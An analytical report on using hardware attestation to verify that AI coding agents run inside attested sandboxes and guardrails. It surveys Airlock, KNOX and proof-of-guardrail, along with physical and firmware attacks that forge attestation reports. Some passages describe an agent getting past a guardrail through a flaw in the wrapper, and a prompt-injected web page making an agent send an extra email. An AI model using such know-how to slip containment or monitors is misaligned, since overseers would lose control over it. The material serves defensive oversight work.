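One organisation can fill several roles, so a reviewer should first ask who fills each. If the invented operator ran the verifier and told its customers that the check had passed, they would still have to trust the operator. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, calls this the standard weakness of a self-report, in which "the witness is also the suspect". Customers can avoid it by checking the evidence themselves or sending it to a verifier that the operator doesn't control.

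### From measurement to comparison

Suppose the invented operator runs each customer's sandbox in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server.

As the host loads the virtual machine, a separate security processor on the chip adds each page of its initial memory to a running hash. For page *i*, it computes:

*D*ᵢ = *H*(*D*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(*p*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the page's contents, *a*ᵢ its address, *t*ᵢ its type and *v*ᵢ its access permissions. The last value is the measurement, *m*. Each hash includes the previous one, so *m* changes if anyone edits an ordinary page, moves it or loads the pages in a different order. In a typical set-up, *m* covers the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel and start-up options, a small set of initial files and the processor's starting state.

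The customer then sends a fresh challenge, an unpredictable number *n* called a nonce. The virtual machine creates a key pair for its encrypted connection with the customer and asks the security processor for a report. The report has room for 64 bytes of the virtual machine's own data, which is enough for a hash of the nonce and the public key *K*:

*u* = *H*(*n*, *K*)

The security processor puts *m*, *u*, the firmware versions and the virtual machine's security settings into a report of about one kilobyte. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into that chip.

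To check the signature, the customer follows a chain of certificates. AMD's root key signs the certificate for the processor family's key, and that key signs the certificate for the individual chip's key. The customer has to start from a copy of AMD's root key that they already trust, because an attacker on the network could supply a fake one. They also check that AMD hasn't revoked the chip's certificate.

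Finally, the customer compares the contents of the report with what they expect. Each check rules out a different problem:

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to AMD's known root key | A report that ordinary software invented or altered |
| The report contains *n* | An old report that someone saved and sent again |
| The report contains *K* | A report from a different machine than the one handling the customer's connection |
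| *m* equals the expected measurement | Different firmware, kernel or start-up options at launch |
| Debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough | The right software with unsafe settings, or on firmware with known flaws |

The check on *K* is easy to overlook, but without it an operator could keep one compliant machine, forward every customer's challenge to it and run the jobs elsewhere, and the other four checks would still pass. Checking *K* assures the customer that their connection ends inside the measured virtual machine, as long as the measured software never reveals the private key.

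The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the measurement may be old. If a virtual machine started three weeks ago, today's report will contain a three-week-old measurement. Birkholz and colleagues also note that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. A customer who wants a recent measurement can ask the operator to start a new virtual machine for each job.

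Sokolov used an emulated Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores measurements, to show that several of these checks can fail separately. The verifier accepted a good, fresh report. When Sokolov changed the measurement representing the AI model, the signature was still valid but the measurement no longer matched. An old report failed the nonce check, and a false record of the agent's output didn't match the hash in the signed report. These tests show that the protocol works, but tests on an emulator can't show how well real hardware protects its keys.

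### Where the expected measurement comes from

If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, the customer can build it and calculate the expected measurement. If the operator publishes only the compiled image, the customer can still calculate the measurement but cannot link it to source code. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that a customer with neither the source code nor the image learns only that "something with this digest is running".

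Imamura proposes two open-source tools, both run inside TEEs, for an operator that wants to keep its code private. The first builds the program and signs a certificate containing the hash of the source code, *h*ₛ, and the measurement of the built program, *m*ᵦ. The second runs automated checks on the same source code and signs a certificate containing *h*ₛ and the results. Both certificates also contain a hash of the build settings.

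The customer checks that the certificates contain the same source and settings hashes, and that *m*ᵦ equals the measurement that the running machine reports. The customer then knows, without seeing the code or the program, that the running program came from source code that got those results. The build doesn't have to be reproducible, because the first tool records which program it produced.

The customer needs to inspect the two tools, or the same problem applies to them. The operator could also run many checks and show customers only the favourable results, so Imamura advises customers to specify the checks they require. The prototype only ran a security scanner on a Python script and produced a signed result. It did not build or deploy a program.

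### Proof that a guardrail ran

An attestation can cover a program's output as well as its code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who offers an AI agent online and says that a program called a guardrail checks the agent's actions or answers. Users can't see whether the guardrail runs, and the developer wants to keep the agent's instructions private.

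In this system, the developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program *f*, which handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. The developer loads *f* into an enclave, a TEE for a single program, and the platform records a measurement *m* of *f*. *f* loads the private agent *s* only after this measurement, so *m* contains no information about the agent.

When a user asks a question *x*, the program produces the response *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). It then computes a commitment to the question and response:

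*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

The platform signs a document that contains *m* and *d*. The user checks the signature, then calculates *m* from the public code and *d* from the question and response. If the signature is valid and both values match, the response came from a program that includes the guardrail. The formula has no nonce, but a user can get much the same effect by adding a few random characters to the question.

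Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, *m* did not match in any of the 10 trials. When they changed a random byte of the signed document, the signature was invalid in all 100 trials, and when they changed the response, *d* did not match in any of the 100 trials. These results are reassuring about the implementation, but any correct use of hashes and signatures should produce them. The trials did not include attacks on the enclave or attempts by the agent to interfere with *f*.

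The protection slowed the agent by 34% on average, and individual steps by 25% to 38%. On one set of questions, the mean time to generate a response rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Producing the signed document took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

The machine's hourly price rose 18.5-fold, from $0.0104 to $0.192, mainly because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. That ratio compares a very small server with a much larger one. The invented operator presumably needs larger servers anyway to run customers' code, so its costs would probably rise by a much smaller factor.

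The experiment used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which rely on Amazon's hypervisor to isolate and measure the program. Users therefore have to trust Amazon. Relying on Amazon would be an improvement if the hypothetical operator rented its servers from Amazon, but would add little if Amazon were the operator.

### Why proof of execution is not proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a proof-of-guardrail as a proof of safety. In their experiment, a content-safety guardrail caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A response could therefore be harmful and still come with a valid proof that the guardrail checked it. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent to get past it.

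*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI systems that score grant applications. Attestation can show that the declared model and scoring rules processed an unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

A signed document could show that an agent's command ran through the published sandbox program, but it would be equally valid if that program had a bug that let code write outside its folder.

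The platform never measures the agent, which runs inside the same enclave as the guardrail. If a flaw in *f* let the agent run arbitrary commands there, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to supply only prompts, which cannot run as code. The invented operator can't do this, because its agents exist to write and run code.

### Airlock and the attested boundary

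*Airlock* comes closest to an attested containment boundary. It runs the agent and the policy enforcer in separate confidential virtual machines. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. It has one virtual device for network connections and another for files, both operated by the enforcer's machine. When the agent asks for a connection, the enforcer checks the destination against the policy before opening the real connection itself. When the agent requests a file, the enforcer resolves the path and won't follow a link outside the folder it shares with the agent.

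The two virtual machines communicate through a region of memory that the host cannot read. Trusted firmware sets this up in four steps:

1. Each virtual machine submits a channel policy that identifies the other by its launch measurement.
2. The firmware checks that the policies agree and that both measurements are correct.
3. It gives the pair exclusive use of the shared memory and stops the agent's virtual machine from sharing any memory with the host.
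4. It adds the accepted channel policy to a measurement in the enforcer's attestation. Nobody can change the policy after this.

A verifier can therefore check what software the enforcer started with, which agent machine it is paired with, that only these two share the memory, and that the agent's machine shares no memory with the host. Airlock's attestation provides evidence about the ways out of the sandbox as well as identifying the software inside, which is all that ordinary sandbox attestation does. This is much closer to the evidence needed to support a claim of containment.

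If the agent and the host cooperated, they could still pass information out through the timing of the agent's operations or through some of the agent's virtual device settings.

The enforcer records the user's list of permitted hosts and folders in a log that begins with its attestation, rather than directly in the attestation. A customer of the invented service would need both the attestation and the logged list to confirm that the mirror was the only permitted destination.

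To measure overhead, the researchers ran 12 tasks six times each with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and compared Airlock with a sandbox in a single confidential virtual machine. The figures therefore exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

| Measure | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 to 91.4 seconds (7% more) |
| Time excluding the AI model and remote tools | 15.5 to 20.7 seconds (33% more) |
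| Data rate between the agent and the enforcer | 51% to 70% lower |
| Most file operations | Up to 14% slower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk immediately | 35% fewer per second |

The total rose by only 7% because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the AI model. A coding service that constantly downloads packages and compiles programs might slow down more.

These figures are estimates because Airlock relies on a security feature of Arm processors that no commercial chip offered when the researchers built it. They tested Airlock's functions in an emulator and its speed on a development board that imitated the feature in software. They say versions for Intel and AMD processors would need those companies' cooperation. The invented operator therefore couldn't deploy Airlock as its designers tested it.

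*Airlock* excludes physical attacks, denial of service, errors in the agent's output, and misuse of permitted remote services. The last exclusion matters most for the example, because it covers a mirror that forwards stolen data to the internet.

### Attesting the policy itself

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) makes the policy the main subject of the attestation. Its system is designed for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI models under official supervision before release.

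For each request, a planning model writes a manifest before the agent sees any untrusted material. The manifest lists the expected tool calls, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, in order. It also lists the system calls, folders and computing resources that those tools need, the regulations that apply, and the conditions for stopping. The TEE signs a document linking the manifest to the user's request, so a reviewer can check that nobody replaced the manifest later.

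A second model then carries out the task, and a monitor compares each action *α* with the next entry in the plan. The monitor allows the action only if:

*H*(*α*) = *H*(*e*ⱼ)

This requires the same tool and parameters in the same position. If a malicious web page causes the agent to try to send an extra email, the hashes will differ and the monitor will block the email.

The monitor can't detect system calls that a running tool makes. KNOX limits those calls with seccomp, Landlock and resource caps. In a test with 100 attempted violations, the monitor alone stopped 74, and the monitor combined with the operating system's limits stopped all 100.

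Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware's signed report covers the policy specifying the system-call and file filters but cannot show that the filters were installed. About a quarter of the protection in the test therefore came from filters whose installation the report did not verify. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that verifiers can confirm that the kernel enforced the network rules, which seems too strong while this gap remains. They propose adding the installed filters to the machine's runtime measurements but leave this to future work.

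A reviewer could partly close the gap by reading the measured software. If the software always installs the filters before running any tool, and stops when it can't, the measurement is indirect evidence that the filters are in place. The reviewer needs the source code for this, because the hash alone doesn't show how the software behaves.

KNOX adds less than 1% to the time an agent takes, although this figure again excludes the overhead of running inside a TEE. Creating and signing the manifest takes about 4.5 milliseconds, compared with at least 4.6 seconds for the planning model to write the plan. The tests used mock tools that returned placeholder answers, so they show that the checks work but not how often an exact plan would interfere with useful work.

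It would probably often get in the way at the invented service. A coding agent runs a test, reads the error and then decides what to do next, so nobody can list its commands in advance. A fixed policy covering every job would suit the service better.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project that Imamura describes, attests a fixed policy in a simpler way. When the virtual machine starts, the host puts the policy's hash in a field of the attestation report and passes the policy itself to a program inside, called the policy engine. The engine checks that the two match before it starts the container. A customer then makes three comparisons:

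1. The launch measurement must match the expected virtual machine software, including the policy engine.
2. The policy field must match the hash of the published policy.
3. The container image's hash, which the policy contains, must match the expected image.

Suppose the invented operator's policy engine enforced the example policy, with its `/work` folder and single mirror. If a staff member added another host to the policy on one server, the policy's hash would change. The engine would reject the new file if the attestation report still contained the old hash, and customers would notice if it contained the new one. Attestation could therefore expose outdated and quietly loosened policies, which a reviewer can't detect by reading the published file.

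An attested policy still has the usual weakness of an allowlist, which is that it doesn't restrict what a program sends through authorised channels. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), which also includes the policy in its attestation, acknowledges that its controls have this limitation.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Even if every check passes, four kinds of problem can remain.

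The launch measurement omits material that the machine loads later. According to Asad and colleagues, it leaves out disks that the virtual machine connects after starting, code that it downloads and any changes made while it runs. At the invented service, the omissions would include every package from the mirror and every line of code the agent writes. *PS-UIE* (2026) finds that existing runtime protections in confidential virtual machines cover the kernel but leave ordinary programs exposed.

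Runtime measurement extends the record to later files. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes files as the virtual machine uses them and writes each hash *h*ᵢ to a log. It also adds the log entry to a protected register, which in simplified form works like this:

*R*ᵢ = *H*(*R*ᵢ₋₁, *h*ᵢ)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. A verifier recalculates the register's final value from the log, and any missing or altered entry produces a mismatch. The verifier can then compare each file with a list of approved versions, or reject versions with known flaws.

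Comparing attested hashes with expected ones would work well for the operator's own sandbox program and proxy, which should be the same on every server, but badly for agent-written code, because nobody has an expected hash for a program the agent has just written. The customer needs a boundary that holds whatever code the agent writes.

An attacker may also compromise the machine after launch. If contained code exploits a memory bug in the kernel, the launch measurement stays the same and the machine can keep producing valid reports. The file log may also miss the attack, which might not create a file. A compromised kernel could stop recording new files, although it couldn't erase earlier entries from the register.

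One way to limit this problem is to put the measuring code where the attacker cannot alter it. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes keeping this code and its records in a protected area inside an application, which the application cannot alter even after it is compromised. Airlock applies a similar idea to whole virtual machines, but a flaw in the component that enforces the protection could still defeat it. *Airlock* states that attestation does not prove that the measured software remains uncompromised.

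A third gap is that attesting a machine does not cover the outside services it uses. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the agent relied on AI models run by other companies, and the measured code showed which services it contacted but not how those services behaved. The invented operator could have its mirror produce its own attestation for customers to check. This would show which software the mirror was running, and reviewers could then read that software's rules on uploads and outside requests. Attesting both machines would still give customers no information about a third machine that they never see.

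The measured code may itself be flawed. Asad and colleagues note that attestation will correctly report the measurement of a backdoored system without revealing the backdoor. Source review, tests and proofs have to show that the software is sound, while attestation shows which version they need to cover.

Attested policies and runtime measurements help with different parts of these problems:

| Gap | Attested policy | Runtime measurement |
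|---|---|---|
| Material loaded later | Covers the policy file | Covers later files if the measuring rules include them |
| Compromise after launch | Doesn't detect it | May detect new or changed files, but can miss attacks in memory |
| Outside services | Shows which ones the code may contact | Covers them only if they produce their own attestations |
| Flaws in the measured code | Doesn't detect them | Can identify versions with known flaws |

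All of these checks also assume that the hardware's signing key stays secret, but someone with physical access to the server may be able to extract it.

### Availability for GPUs

The invented claim concerns code that agents write, most of which probably runs on CPUs. GPU attestation matters if customers' code uses GPUs, or if the operator also claims to be running a particular AI model. A GPU has its own firmware and memory, so it needs its own measurement.

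NVIDIA already sells GPUs that support remote attestation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. KNOX used an H100, a Hopper GPU, with an Intel confidential virtual machine.

For eight-GPU systems with H100 or H200 chips, NVIDIA offers a mode that places all eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them inside one confidential virtual machine and measures both the GPUs and the switches. This mode leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. For the newer Blackwell B200, NVIDIA's release notes list a generally available mode with one GPU per confidential virtual machine.

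Attestation for a whole rack is newer. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would begin offering Vera Rubin racks in the second half of the year. NVIDIA has since announced that the platform is in full production, with encrypted connections and hardware attestation across the rack. The programme for the CC Summit (2026) in June included an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. A reviewer should therefore ask whether an operator's report covers the whole rack or only part of it.

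For the invented claim, a valid attestation could show that a customer's connection ends in a virtual machine that started with the reviewed sandbox software. If the attestation report includes the policy's hash, it could also show that the machine started with the published policy. The attestation would not show that the software had no flaws or remained uncompromised, or that the mirror followed its own rules. It would cover only the machines that produced a report, so other customers' jobs could still be running outside the boundary.

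## Deciding whether to trust the hardware behind an attestation

Attestation moves the customer's trust from the operator to the company that made the chip. The customer must trust that company to keep its root key secret, certify only genuine chips, write sound firmware and revoke keys that leak. If the company signed one false certificate, a program imitating a secure chip could produce reports that pass every check.

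Trusting the chip maker is often reasonable, since it has little to gain from hiding one operator's mistakes. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) makes a more cautious assumption, that manufacturers would not launch indiscriminate attacks on their own products. This does not rule out a targeted attack, such as one ordered by a government.

Customers also depend on outsiders to find flaws in the chips. Downing reported in September 2026 that Intel's new programme for reporting flaws offers no rewards (*Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*), so fewer people may look for them.

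### Who holds the machine

Chip makers design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware. But many services use TEEs precisely so that their users don't have to trust the operator, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail*.

If the hypothetical operator rents its servers from an independent cloud provider, this gap may not matter much. The operator chooses the software but can't open the servers, so to tamper with the hardware it would need help from someone with access to the provider's data centre. The customer then has to trust the chip maker and the provider, but not the operator.

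If the operator owns its servers, as large AI laboratories often do, or is itself the cloud provider, the company whose claims the customer wants to check also guards the hardware. A cloud provider may not even need to tamper with the hardware if the attestation relies on the provider's own hypervisor, as it does in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

This problem affects some of the largest AI companies. *TDXRay* (2026), which describes a software attack on Intel's confidential virtual machines, lists Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI as companies that publicly rely on confidential computing to keep customers' use of AI models private. Google and Microsoft also run major clouds.

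### What the physical attacks achieved

According to *Lessons Learned*, most security models for applications left out physical attacks because such attacks took so much money and skill. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. In autumn 2025, researchers published three much cheaper attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. A fourth, DDRop, followed in September 2026. All four require physical access to the server and control of its system software, and an operator that owns its servers has both.

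The table combines figures from KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM; SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; Chuang and colleagues; and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). Intel's SGX is designed to protect single programs, and Intel's TDX is designed to protect whole virtual machines. SEV-SNP is AMD's equivalent of TDX.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected | Forged attestations |
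|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Possible on SGX, because the attack can expose attestation keys |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | SGX, with DDR4 memory | Yes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Yes, on SGX and TDX |
| DDRop | $159 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Yes, on TDX |

These figures understate what the first attack of each kind cost. The $159, for example, covers one set of parts from a batch of ten and excludes research and assembly. But the DDRop designs are public, so anyone who copies the attack can skip most of the research.

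The attacks also need little time at the server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes. For DDRop, the attacker needs one short visit to install a device and can do the rest through software.

In TEE.fail, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had Intel's "UpToDate" status. With such a key, they could sign a report for any software on any computer, including one with no TEE. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without protection while passing NVIDIA's check. On AMD machines, they extracted a program's signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, which breached confidentiality but did not forge AMD's attestation reports.

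DDRop can forge a report without stealing a key. The researchers started a virtual machine with software they chose, and the Intel hardware signed a valid report containing the measurement of a different, trusted machine. A dishonest operator could do the same to run an unreviewed sandbox program while showing customers the measurement of the reviewed one.

### How the chip makers replied

Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory protection and that it would not list them as official vulnerabilities. It took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to the October 2025 article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

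De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider". The chip makers' documents support a narrower promise of protection against the provider's software, but not against an employee who opens the server. A customer who has read only the broader promise could easily misjudge how far to trust an attestation.

Software updates can't repair the underlying weakness in current processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that such updates can't change its memory encryption hardware. Intel recommended a stronger integrity mode, available on its newer processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode stops an attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but DDRop has since shown that an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine.

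### What changed in 2026

AMD has become somewhat more willing to fix flaws that it considers out of scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), an August bulletin, describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor that signs attestation reports. AMD still placed the attack outside its threat model but released firmware fixes.

Intel is retiring SGX. The Xeon 7 will be the last processor to include it, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026). The retirement simplifies the choice of products but doesn't remove the risk of physical attacks, because TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX.

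*AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported a more direct response in November. However, it appears to concern Versal Gen 2, a family of reconfigurable chips, not the EPYC processors that cloud servers use. It also describes protection for the silicon itself, whereas the four attacks targeted the connection between the processor and its memory.

Researchers also found ways to forge AMD reports without physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware covered one called Fabricked, which a malicious cloud host could carry out. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack that let a malicious hypervisor forge valid reports. These attacks fall within AMD's threat model, since SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious hypervisor.

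### Firmware versions and revoked keys

The easiest remedy is to reject reports from machines with outdated firmware. This helps against software flaws once the chip maker has fixed them, provided that vulnerable firmware can't produce a report showing a newer version.

A verifier has to know which values show that a server has been fixed. For the flaw in its August bulletin, AMD lists a bit in the platform information that identifies servers with the fix. AMD also notes that one of the firmware version numbers did not change in the update for its EPYC 7003 processors, so a verifier who checked only that number could not tell whether a server had the update. AMD released the server updates in November and December 2025, about eight months before the bulletin. During that time, outside reviewers had no public explanation of why the update mattered.

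Version checks do not protect against TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated machines. If a key is stolen, the chip maker can revoke it by adding its certificate to a public list, and verifiers then stop accepting it. But someone first has to discover the theft, and an operator that extracted a key from its own server would have no reason to report it.

Revocation can also be slow. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that a machine's owner has to report a compromise to the chip maker and wait for it to act, and proposes that organisations keep their own revocation lists. This would help an honest owner whose server an intruder had compromised, but not the customers of a dishonest owner.

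### Evidence of who holds a machine, and where

An ordinary attestation doesn't identify the machine's owner or location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research showing that an attacker could divert a customer's connection to a compromised server because the customer checks only the software. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none prevented this kind of attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

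Sakurai thinks the danger is narrower. If the report covers the server's own key, as it does for the invented service, the attacker would need to steal a private key, which Sakurai assumes would take a physical attack. On that view, a customer who knows that trustworthy people have physical control of the machine has dealt with both problems.

Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, has four steps:

1. The organisation that holds a server reads the chip's unique identifier from evidence signed by the chip maker.
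2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier.
3. The customer checks the attestation in the usual way.
4. The customer confirms that the identifier in the attestation matches the one in the certificate.

A report from another machine would fail the last step, even if an attacker had signed it with a key stolen from that machine. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware.

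Several similar schemes exist. The comparison below comes mainly from Sakurai, who has a competing design to promote. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) gives Intel's own description of the second scheme.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK keys | AMD, for cloud providers registered with it | AMD processors only |
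| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner | Intel processors only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that holds the machine | The customer must trust that organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a virtual version of one | That component has weaknesses of its own and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of independent organisations | Registering a machine is costly |

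The first four can show that a machine belongs to a reputable cloud provider. They would have exposed an operator that claimed to rent from such a provider while running jobs on a tampered server in its own building. If the operator openly owns the machines, customers learn nothing new from its signature. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines.

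Proof of Cloud is more useful in that case because outsiders take part. Its members keep a shared, append-only registry of where each chip is located, and adding a machine requires a majority vote. The evidence can include visits witnessed by members and radio beacons that reveal tampering. This would replace the invented operator's own statement about its servers with one from several organisations it doesn't control. But a witnessed visit establishes where a chip was that day, and the operator could open the server the following week.

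### Seals and inspections

Tamper-evident seals can cover the time between visits. An inspector fits a seal that nobody can remove without leaving a trace, and a later inspector checks it. To deter an attack that takes three minutes, the seal has to protect the memory and its connections as well as the processor.

Elod, a user of Intel's support forum, asked the company whether a physical audit followed by locking up the server would guarantee that nobody had already extracted its key. It wouldn't, because an inspector might find a device still attached to the memory but would find no trace of a key copied earlier. The server would need to be sealed before the operator first received it, or the chip would need a new key after sealing. De Meulemeester and colleagues also warn that attackers could plant a device during delivery, so even a new server needs protection in transit.

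Seals also make maintenance harder. Data centre staff regularly replace faulty memory, and every repair would break the seal. The operator would have to call a witness for each one or take the server out of service. Seals would give very little assurance to a reviewer who accepted unexplained breaks. Sealing only a small group of servers for the most sensitive jobs may therefore be more realistic than sealing all of them.

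### Asking more than one chip maker

A customer could require attestations from two chip makers, so that a leaked root key or firmware flaw at one company would not be enough to deceive the customer. *Mior*, for example, affects AMD's technology but not Intel's.

Requiring a second attestation helps only if the two are independent, and those from the usual combination of an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU aren't. In the TEE.fail experiment, once the researchers could forge the Intel report, they could attach an NVIDIA report from elsewhere. The second signature therefore adds little unless something that doesn't depend on either report alone ties both to the same machine.

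The hypothetical operator could enforce its network allowlist on hardware from two chip makers by sending all traffic through two proxies in turn, one on an Intel server and one on an AMD server. If someone forged only one proxy's attestation, the other proxy would still block traffic that isn't on the allowlist. But the sandbox runs on one processor at a time, so the customer would still depend on a single chip maker for the rule about writing files and for evidence that traffic can't bypass the proxies.

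Using hardware from two chip makers also gives limited protection against the owner of the machines. The same kinds of physical attack work on Intel and AMD hardware, though the researchers did not forge reports on both in every case. An owner might need two sets of equipment and more expertise, which is a modest obstacle for a company that runs a data centre.

### Whether attestation is still worth having

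An operator that owns its servers controls the software and can open the machines whenever it likes. The equipment for forging an attestation this way costs less than many of the parts in the server, its designs are public, and a successful forgery looks like a valid report. The chip makers say they don't defend against such physical attacks. A reviewer who needs protection from a determined, dishonest owner should therefore give an Intel or AMD attestation very little weight unless an outsider controls access to the hardware.

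But most failures at an honest company involve no forgery, and attestation still catches an outdated sandbox program or a mistaken change to an attested policy. An intruder who breaks in over the network also can't attach a device to the memory, although firmware flaws like Fabricked might make the device unnecessary. In these cases, attestation is still much better evidence than the operator's own statement.

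Attestation also makes lying harder. Without it, an operator can mislead customers with a false sentence on its website. To forge attestations, someone has to plan the fraud, handle the hardware and keep quiet about it afterwards. That creates witnesses and physical evidence, and makes it hard to claim an honest mistake. The price of the parts is therefore a poor measure of how hard forgery is.

A stolen Intel key can be used to sign reports for any number of computers, so an operator might need to tamper with only one server to deceive every customer. Customers could make this harder by recording the chip identifier in each report and comparing their records, since they might notice thousands of simultaneous jobs attributed to the same chip. To avoid detection, the operator would then have to compromise many servers, which would involve more staff and a greater risk that one of them would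 reveal the deception.

For the invented claim, a valid attestation from a server held by an independent cloud provider could show which boundary surrounds a customer's job, if the chip maker and the cloud provider are trustworthy and the firmware has no unpatched flaws. If the operator owns the server, the same attestation is good evidence against a mistake but weak evidence against deliberate fraud, unless outsiders have controlled who can access the hardware since before it arrived.

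## Checking that every workload runs inside the boundary

Even a trustworthy attestation covers only the machine that produced it. The operator could run the same agents on a second machine with no sandbox, and that machine would never fail a check because nobody outside the operator would know to request an attestation from it.

The fuller wording of the invented claim covers only code in a customer's sandbox, so it would still be true if the operator ran half its jobs outside a sandbox. The operator needs to add that every agent job runs in a sandbox. This is a claim of absence, because it means that no job runs anywhere else.

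### Why absence is hard to demonstrate

A single job running outside the boundary refutes the claim that every workload runs inside it. To support the claim, a reviewer needs a complete list of the places where a job could run, evidence about each place, and some reason to think that nothing changed between checks. The list is the hardest part, because the operator normally supplies it and a reviewer can't tell from the list alone whether a server is missing.

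To check that every workload runs inside the boundary, a reviewer has to find something that every workload needs and that an outsider can control or count. Every workload needs a chip, time on that chip and electricity, and most also need data and a network connection. Counting copies of the software doesn't help, because anyone with access to a sandbox program or an AI model can copy it without changing the original.

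### How Apple lets users withhold their data

The strongest public example concerns user data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for a user's phone or computer. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody except the user can read these requests, not even its own staff. That promise depends on a negative claim, that no server running unpublished software can read a user's data.

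The user's device enforces this claim each time it sends a request:

1. Apple records the measurements of each software release in a public transparency log, which it can't quietly edit later.
2. The device asks for available servers, and a load balancer offers it a small subset.
3. The device checks each server's certificate and confirms that the server's attested measurements match a release in the log.
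4. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can read it.

A server that runs any other software can't decrypt the request. The claim holds however many such servers Apple owns, so the user doesn't need a list of Apple's machines. The load balancers and other supporting machines don't have the decryption keys either.

A log entry shows that a release exists but not that it is safe, so Apple also publishes the compiled software. It promises to do this within 90 days of adding a release to the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. Devices may therefore trust a release for up to 90 days before outsiders can examine it. A malicious release could do harm in that time, although Apple could not remove the evidence from the log.

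Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment that lets researchers start a published software release on their own Mac, send it requests, change it and debug it. The software needs only minor modifications to run this way. Apple has also published the source code of some important components, including the program on the user's device that checks the servers. It offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding flaws, including $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

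### What users still have to trust Apple for

In the original design, Apple makes the chips, owns the servers, writes the software and supplies the device that checks them. The physical attacks on Intel and AMD servers show why it matters who has physical access to the hardware, and Apple both has that access and certifies the hardware. If Apple wanted to deceive its users, it could issue a certificate to a server that reports false measurements, or change the checking program on their devices.

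Apple has added obstacles to both hardware tampering and spying on particular people. It photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it and switching on a tamper sensor. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. The server gets the certificate that users' devices require only after these checks.

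The routing makes it difficult to send a chosen person's request to a compromised server. Another company relays the request and hides the user's internet address, and the load balancer receives nothing that identifies the user. Someone who secretly compromised one server would get a small, roughly random share of the requests. They would have to compromise many servers to reach a particular person, and Apple expects people to notice that.

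An outside auditor also examines how Apple prepares its servers and keeps checking them. Apple publishes a new report every quarter covering the previous 12 months. As of July 2026, the latest report covered the year to the end of April. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services.

### Outside findings and the move to Google's data centres

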